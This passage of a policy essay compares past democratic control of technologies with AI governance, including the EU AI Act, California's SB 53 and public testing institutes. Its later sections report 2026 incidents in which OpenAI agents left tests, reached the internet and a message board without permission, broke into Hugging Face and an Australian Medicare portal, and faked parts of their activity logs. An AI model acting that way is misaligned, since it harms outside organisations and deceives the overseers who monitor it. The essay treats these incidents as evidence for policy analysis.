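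*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) credits the conference's success to the scientists who raised the alarm. They had every incentive to keep working, so people believed them when they stopped. Few people had a financial stake in gene splicing in 1974, and Berg thought the same method would fail on questions with strong economic interests or deep ethical conflict.

Asilomar involved little democratic control because the scientists chose both the questions and the answers. Berg accepts that they left out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes, which he says were still far off. Congress enacted no legal controls on the research, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, did. The National Library of Medicine, which credits self-regulation with avoiding legislation, is therefore wrong to state that no federal, state or local proposal for such controls became law.

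### A lay review board: Cambridge

In early 1976 Harvard planned to refit a laboratory for P3 recombinant DNA experiments. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that the university had announced a public meeting about the work in a newspaper's classified pages without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, a local weekly picked up the story, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called hearings. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* dates the first hearing to 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by radical scientists who had helped start the dispute. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

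The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed a board of residents to advise the city, including a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. He picked them himself, whereas modern citizens' assemblies use a lottery. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected the two obvious designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would spend its time fighting over the neutral members. He thought a board of scientists would be caught up in the same dispute, because scientists disagreed about the danger and few were undecided.

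The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would (Cambridge Day, 2026). Its members agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. On 7 February 1977, the council voted nine to none to turn their advice into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, required EK2 bacteria for P3 work, banned anything more hazardous, and set up a permanent biohazards committee. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Vellucci voted for the ordinance although he had wanted a ban, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*.

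The Cambridge case supports Dahl's view that citizens can judge an acceptable risk if competing experts explain it to them. It is weaker evidence that citizens can correct the experts, since the board largely accepted the NIH's approach. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city's extra rules forbade work the NIH allowed. According to Berg, researchers have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The added safeguards therefore probably prevented very little harm, though nobody could have known that in 1977.

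The ordinance mattered more once companies arrived, because the NIH guidelines did not bind firms that took no federal money. But Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 one, and that the biohazards committee had run short of members by 1979. Biogen, a biotechnology company planning a Cambridge laboratory, helped to revive the city's rules because it preferred known rules to the uncertainty in neighbouring cities. Somerville had no ordinance, and another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site there when officials seemed ready to ban the research.

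Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the city's biosafety ordinance, then the most restrictive in the country, helped to anchor the industry there. The ordinance can't have been the main attraction, since Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard and MIT, but it plainly did not drive the industry away. Biogen refused to accept a full permit review every year, because the city could then have closed a plant that had cost millions, and Cambridge settled for an annual inspection. AI developers, with far more money at stake, are likely to raise the same objection to licences that expire.

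### A legal limit and a licence: embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978. Britain appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982, the committee reported in July 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act on 1 November 1990, twelve years after the birth, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

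The committee's hardest problem was embryo research. Some people regarded an embryo as a human being from filled fertilisation, while others saw a cluster of cells that might help to cure infertility, and no evidence could settle the disagreement. The Department of Health and Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) proposed a compromise that allowed research for 14 days after fertilisation. BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* explains that this is roughly when the embryo's three basic layers form. The rule is also far easier to enforce than one about when life begins, because an inspector can count days.

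The Act put the 14-day limit on embryo research into law. It also prohibited certain activities without a licence, according to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. A new authority began licensing clinics and laboratories in 1991. In the United States, a federal report suggested the same limit in 1979, but Congress never enacted it, and American scientists follow it as a guide, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

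Britain's delay in legislating may have saved embryo research. In 1985 a large majority of MPs gave initial approval to a bill that would have banned it, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time. Researchers and patients spent the next five years making their case, and Parliament then allowed the research. A faster Parliament would probably have banned it.

By 2024, the UK Parliament's legal limit on embryo research had lasted more than thirty years because, for most of that time, scientists could not keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. After laboratories reached 13 days, the licensing authority recommended in 2024 that the limit be extended to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024).

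### Approval before sale: medicines

In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug called sulfanilamide in a poisonous liquid and sold it as a syrup. More than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the syrup for safety. The next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object in time, the manufacturer could sell the drug.

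In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept asking for better evidence. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe malformations in babies, and estimates of the number of children harmed worldwide run to about 10,000. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company needed the FDA's positive approval to sell a new drug, rather than just the absence of an objection. The company also had to show through proper trials that the drug worked, as well as being safe.

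A drug company tests its own new drugs and pays for most of the testing. It starts with laboratory and animal studies, submits its plans to the FDA before giving the drug to people, and then usually runs three phases of human trials, growing from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA examines the results and can withdraw its approval later if new dangers appear. Congress sets the standard and leaves each decision to the agency's scientists, so voters control the system without judging individual drugs.

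Requiring approval for new drugs delays their release. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after 1962. Researchers still dispute how much of that fall the 1962 law caused, because other countries saw declines too. But agencies do have the incentive he worried about, since they get blamed when a bad drug kills people and rarely when people die waiting for a good one. It took protests by AIDS patients in the late 1980s to push the FDA towards faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases.

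### Refusing too much: genetically modified crops in Europe

Some countries banned genetically modified (GM) food while accepting medicines made with the same techniques, which Berg found paradoxical. Several European Union governments blocked all approvals of new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization, and a panel ruled in their favour in 2006. Since 2015 EU members have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory without proving a danger to health or the environment, and more than half soon did. European farmers grow almost no GM crops, though they feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya.

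Many scientists regard the European policy on GM crops as a serious mistake. The European Commission's review, *A Decade of EU-Funded GMO Research* (2010), covered more than 130 projects and concluded that GM plants are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%. Critics add that the policy discouraged African governments from allowing crops that their farmers could have used, partly because those governments feared losing European customers.

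Defenders of limits on genetically modified (GM) crops answer that people objected not only to safety risks but also to companies owning patents on seeds, to farming that relies on herbicides, and to pollen drifting into organic fields. A majority may reasonably dislike a kind of farming even if the food it produces is safe to eat. The benefits also vary. The US National Academies, in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no greater risk to health from GM food, but also no sign that the crops had sped up the long-run growth of American yields.

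Europe's refusal of genetically modified (GM) crops looks wrong as a judgement about risk. It is easier to defend as a choice about farming, although governments often presented it as a matter of safety, and African farmers had no vote in it. Recombinant DNA research began under equally strong suspicion, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) included an amendment procedure in its guidelines and relaxed them as evidence accumulated. European restrictions on GM crops changed far less in response to new evidence.

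### What made control possible, and how AI compares

These cases cannot prove which conditions matter most, because somebody managed to impose control in all of them. A fair test would include more failures. But the cases suggest which features made control easier, and frontier AI has only some of those features.

| Feature | Where it helped | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few sites | Austria had one nuclear plant to stop | Favourable for training, unfavourable once a model's weights spread |
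| Visible equipment | Harvard had to build a special laboratory | Favourable for data centres, unfavourable for the work inside them |
| Slow development | Britain had 12 years to legislate on IVF | Unfavourable |
| Public funding | Congress could stop paying for the SST | Unfavourable |
| Agreed danger | Thalidomide had visibly harmed children | Mixed: much public worry, little agreement on the threat |
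| Weak commercial pressure | Few investors had a stake in gene splicing in 1974 | Very unfavourable |
| Little military value | The SST was a civil aircraft | Very unfavourable |

AI depends on hardware, which makes it easier to control than people tend to expect of software. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city and cannot be hidden from the grid operator. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. The United States already uses this dependence as a means of control, and has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. Gene splicing had no comparable point of control, because any decent laboratory could do it. Even so, an inspector outside a data centre cannot tell whether the chips are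 being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Developers also need less computing power to reach a given level of ability as training methods improve.

Austria's nuclear ban held partly because reactors cannot be copied digitally, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights can run it wherever there are enough chips. Private investment in AI also deprives governments of the control over public funding that Congress used to stop the SST and the NIH used to regulate biologists. AI's military value gives governments a reason not to use the controls they still have. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and officials who fear falling behind China are unlikely to regulate strictly. In this respect nuclear weapons are a closer precedent than any of the civilian technologies, and no electorate authorised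 them in advance.

Medicines are the most encouraging comparison. Drug companies are rich and mostly private, and they push hard for approval, yet the FDA can refuse them because they earn nothing from a drug they are not allowed to sell. The same pressure works on foreign firms that want American customers. A government could similarly require developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, but this would miss models that developers use only internally. The FDA's requirement that companies submit their plans before testing a drug on people is a better precedent for internal use.

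Refusal was also easier when nobody had begun to depend on the technology. The American SST had not yet carried passengers, and Zwentendorf had not yet supplied power. AI is already in wide use, so a government that tried to withdraw existing models would be taking away something its voters use. But refusing a model that no developer has trained yet would take away only the benefits people hope for.

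## Why law arrives later than the technology

A technology is easiest to refuse before people depend on it, so a law on AI works best if it comes early. Few laws do, because the legislature's vote is only one of five stages. Officials have to notice the technology, politicians have to agree on what to do about it, and a legislature has to pass the text. Technical bodies then write standards for how engineers should comply, and a regulator enforces the law. The European Union's AI Act, which had reached enforcement by the end of 2026, shows how long each stage can take.

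### From proposal to standards

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it did not fit these categories. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to selected users ten months before the proposal. Officials could have known about the technology, but few people in politics yet saw why it mattered.

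ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. A week later, the member states' governments agreed on a common position that left most of the detail on general-purpose AI to a later measure. The European Parliament added duties for developers of such models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In December, negotiators agreed that every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

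Legal checks, translation into the EU's 24 languages and the final votes took almost eight more months. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

Companies wanted standards to explain what the EU's AI Act required of them, such as what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for a high-risk system. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to finish these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. National governments were also slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, gives both delays as reasons for changing the timetable. It postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment, credit and education by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices by a year, to 2 August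 2028.

According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the Commission had proposed that the duties begin after the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for recruitment and similar uses. Legislators instead made the latest date the fixed start date, which gave companies certainty but removed the public's chance of an earlier start.

Some systems may remain exempt from the duties for much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in mid-2027 could avoid the duties until its maker changes the design significantly.

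### What the EU has enforced so far

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to cover the year without enforcement with alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members in June 2026, two months before enforcement could begin.

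Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

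Formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

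In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

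The Act may not cover these hacks, because it exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption applies to the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking disagreed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, saying the hacks could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption makes sense for products that can hurt outsiders only after they are sold, but an agent with internet access can hurt them during a test.

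In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, but a spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information". It had announced no finding that any developer had broken the Act, and no national authority appears to have fined anyone under it. The requests are legally binding, so enforcement has begun, more than five years after the Act was proposed.

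### How far AI moves while a law is made

If an ability doubles every *d* months and a legislature spends *L* months on a law, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in that time. METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently.

| Period | *L* in months | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Omnibus, proposal to entry into force | 8 | 2.2 times | 4 times |
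| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 48 times | 860 times |
| AI Act, proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 63 | 510 times | 55,000 times |

The seven-month column better describes what happened between 2021 and 2024. The four-month column applies to a law that starts now if the recent pace holds, though nobody can promise that it will hold for five years. If an ability doubles every *d* months, a legislature that wants to finish before the ability has grown by a factor of *k* has *d* × log₂(*k*) months. For tenfold growth, that is about 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one.

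The calculation does not measure danger. A model that completes tasks 48 times as long is not 48 times as harmful, and even a very limited model can produce fake sexual images of real people. Some risks may hardly change as models complete longer tasks, while others may appear suddenly, for example when a model becomes able to carry out a whole cyberattack unaided.

Growth in AI capability does not by itself make a law obsolete. The AI Act's ban on social scoring works the same way however capable the software becomes. The Act's 2021 draft went out of date because it classified AI by intended use, and a new kind of product had no single use. Something similar may be happening with agents, which act on a user's behalf over many steps. The European Commission has described its regulatory thinking about them as "only preliminary". For legislators, rapid growth is best treated as a warning that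 a law's categories may stop fitting, and a two-year-old draft needs checking for that before a vote.

### Faster kinds of regulation

A legislature can settle the aims of a law and delegate the details to a body that can change them sooner. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission may change that number by drafting the change, consulting national experts and sending the text to the Parliament and the governments. If neither objects within a set period, normally three months, the change becomes law. This is much quicker than passing a new Act, but fewer elected officials look at the decision and most voters never hear of it. Delegation can also weaken rules. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit some high-risk duties where other EU product law gives equal protection, and voters have to trust the Commission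 to judge whether the protection is equal.

Codes of practice are even quicker to produce than most standards. For general-purpose models, the Commission appointed independent experts, who wrote several drafts and took comments from companies, academics and campaigners. They published the final code in July 2025, less than a year after the Act entered into force. Developers can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show it some other way. Most of the relevant developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. But the regulated companies help to shape the rules and can then decline them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter which says that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims.

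Duties could also start automatically when a model reaches a measured level of ability. Legislators would choose an ability, a test, a score and a consequence. For instance, they could require an outside audit before a developer uses any model that can complete a certain share of realistic cyberattacks. The law would then be in place before the model existed. The weakness of this approach is its reliance on the test. METR has already had to add longer tasks to test the best models, and a developer might train a model to score just below the line. Whoever maintains the test would also gain a good deal of legislative power. The AI Act's count of training operations is harder to dispute, but it doesn't measure ability.

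An expiry clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces politicians to re-examine the evidence, and it limits the damage from a bad early guess, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. But a useful law can lapse because the legislature is deadlocked. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. Expiry therefore suits licences better than restrictions, because opponents of a restriction need only block a vote until the law expires.

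A standing regulator avoids much of the delay because it already has staff and powers when a new model appears. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and weights, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the examiners did. When it chooses outside experts, it has to consider any contract they had with the developer during the previous year.

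The office is small for such strong powers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. A legislature that relies on a regulator gives up direct control of individual decisions, and gets little in return if the regulator cannot hire people who understand the models. Those people can usually earn more at the companies they would inspect.

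Regulators could use AI themselves to read developers' filings, look for conflicts between draft rules or run tests. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, and blame part of the delay on the crude ways institutions record what people care about. They argue that a record of people's values and the reasons behind them would let AI systems apply those values to new situations and help correct rules sooner. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical. It would also do little to speed up negotiations like those that delayed the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, in which France and the Parliament wanted different things. And a regulator that depended on a developer's model to examine that developer would have an obvious conflict of interest.

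### Whether the delay is a choice

Some of the AI Act's delays had nothing to do with technology. Legislators chose to leave a year between the start of duties and their enforcement, and to give makers of high-risk systems more time. They could also act quickly. The Commission proposed the Omnibus, which postponed the main part of the Act, on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed duties would have begun six days later. The Omnibus took eight months to pass, compared with 39 for the original Act. An amendment is easier to write than a new law, but a firm deadline and agreement among governments clearly helped.

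Governments can also act without a new law. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and ten days after a leak of users' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In January 2025, the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two days after asking its makers for information.

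In a similar case in the United States, voters received calls on 21 January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission ruled 18 days later that a 1991 law on artificial voices in automated calls covered AI voices, and later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. Laws against fraud likewise apply whether or not the fraudster uses AI. A revised EU law on defective products, due to take effect on 9 December 2026, expressly covers software.

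These cases are good evidence that law can sometimes keep up, but each regulator was quick because a legislature had done the slow work years earlier. The data protection law that Italy used took more than six years from proposal to application. It was broad enough to cover a product that nobody had imagined in 2012, and an authority with the power to issue orders was already in place. Where existing law is narrower, new law is still necessary. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation under its existing law on online platforms in January 2026, when manipulated sexual images made with the chatbot Grok spread on X. Legislators also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that make such images, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

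That ban should keep up fairly well as the technology changes. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), it covers systems meant to produce the images and systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The recitals (the explanatory notes at the head of the law) tie adequacy to the state of the art, so the requirement rises as safeguards improve, without any amendment to the text. But a company can't be sure in advance that its safeguards are good enough.

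A more serious limit of general law is that liability makes a company pay only after somebody has suffered harm and proved who caused it. That may deter a developer from selling a carelessly made medical chatbot, but no court could make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Fraud law does not help if an AI agent causes damage that nobody intended. The critics of the pacing problem are right about most everyday harms, but they are much less convincing about the risks that people want rules for in advance.

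### Speed and error

Obsolete reports that Amodei called legislatures too slow to help write the values document for Anthropic's models, and said this slowness was also why people should be careful about regulating AI. He is right about the drafting, because Anthropic can revise its document whenever it learns something, and a parliament that had approved the wording in 2021 would have left out most of what matters now.

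A legislature could let a company write the document but set some of its requirements, for instance that a model never help anyone seize power illegally. A standing regulator could then check each new version, as the FDA checks each new drug. The slowness of parliaments is a good reason to divide the work this way, but it doesn't justify leaving all of it to a company, which can change its rules quickly for bad reasons as well as good ones.

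Delay can also improve a law, as it probably did with embryo research in Britain. An AI Act passed in 2022 would probably have had no proper rules for general-purpose models. In both cases people learned something during the delay, and the harm done meanwhile was bearable. The postponement of the high-risk duties is harder to judge. It may lead to better standards, but until December 2027 people denied a job or a loan by a faulty system will lack the protections the Act was meant to give them. If a model might escape its developer's control, waiting a few years could be a mistake that no later law could repair.

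It therefore makes sense to act quickly where a decision is easy to reverse and to take longer over permanent rules. The EU now has a procedure for urgent cases that lets the European Commission order interim measures on a preliminary finding that a developer has broken the Act, even before it opens formal proceedings. Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. A mistaken interim order would cost a developer some sales, which is less serious than a bad statute that might last for decades. However, the example given in the rules is keeping a model off the EU market, which would do little about a model used only in its developer's own laboratory.

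## How public authorities find out what AI developers are doing

Governments depend on developers for most of what they know about frontier AI, because developers hold the models, run most of the tests and employ most of the people who can interpret the results. The only full record of what a model did during a test may be on its developer's computers, whereas outsiders can see car crashes on public roads and drug side effects in hospitals. Emergency powers are of little use to an authority that doesn't know there is an emergency, and the European Commission learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press.

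This dependence worsens what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on limited evidence and risking harm by waiting. A government can ease the dilemma by getting better evidence sooner. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to do this, in which developers manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, and public bodies check their claims. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 tested such arrangements.

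### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the details of Hugging Face's announcement come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

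| Date (2026) | What happened and who knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then repairs the system and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
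| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it, having reported it to law enforcement |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start halting the tests and then to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, including the warnings it missed |

The public heard about the attack within five days because the victim noticed it. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible, and told the public the next day. But it took five more weeks to disclose the earlier warnings. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) omitted them and described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later the company corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI was still investigating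 in July, and its August report was fairly candid, but the company chose what to tell people and when.

The second break-in was at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of government messages, which a minister released in November at a senator's request.

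| Date (2026) | What happened and who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past tests and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email |
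| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform an intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| By 24 September | The public knows, as Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) shows |

OpenAI said the agent had not reached patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

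Australia waited 83 days for that email. A legal duty to report could have shortened the wait by roughly a month, because OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach until August. Only better monitoring inside the company could have prevented the rest of the delay. Australian officials then added their own delay. The head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The portal had already been offline for three days when he wrote, so secrecy was no longer needed to stop other attackers from using the flaw.

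### Public testing institutes

Some governments test models themselves. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, to measure dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping people make biological weapons. The United States followed with a centre now called CAISI. Developers usually give these bodies access to models shortly before release, but neither country's law requires them to.

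The British institute had warned that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations. OpenAI cited this finding when it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, which involved Sol and one other model. But the institute had tested a model's capabilities and had no way of seeing what OpenAI's agents were already doing. Testing before release would also have missed the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The Medicare breach also involved an unreleased model.

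Testing institutes would need access to models that developers use only internally. Developers can reasonably object that every extra copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. The institutes can avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's own servers, but they would then depend on the developer to give them the right model with the right settings.

### Incident reports and published safety plans

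California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out what they must disclose.

| What developers disclose | To whom | By when |
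|---|---|---|
| A plan for managing catastrophic risks | The public | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| A report on each new model | The public | Before release |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets out in writing |
| "Critical safety incidents" | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

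A large developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day searching for past incidents, so the fine is unlikely to matter much to it.

California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. In August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law arguably did not apply. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

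- the model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour;
- it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception much easier to establish, though the link to a catastrophe is still debatable. It also shows a flaw in the definition, because an official may need a detailed report to tell whether an incident meets the conditions, but the developer must file a report only if it does. Even then, the law requires little more than a date and a short description.

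Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt. If such a rule had SB 53's 15-day limit, California could have learned of the unauthorised internet access by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the rule would have worked only if the team that saw the activity had recognised it as reportable. OpenAI says the managers who handled the July outage did not know what the team had seen, so they could not have reported it.

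The Medicare breach would not have met California's definition either, since it injured nobody. If it had, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California, which might not have told Australia. Australia is considering its own reporting law, which OpenAI says it would welcome. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier, stricter Californian bill, has also asked California to extend SB 53 to incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

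New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, it uses California's definition of an incident, so New York will get faster reports of the same rare events.

The published safety plans may be even less informative. SB 53 sets no particular standards for what the plans must contain, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Developers therefore have to keep only the promises they choose to make, which gives them a reason to promise little. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, tip-offs and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs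 the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The plans are still useful because a journalist or prosecutor can compare a company's conduct with what it said it would do. But reading a plan would not have revealed to either of them that OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alert.

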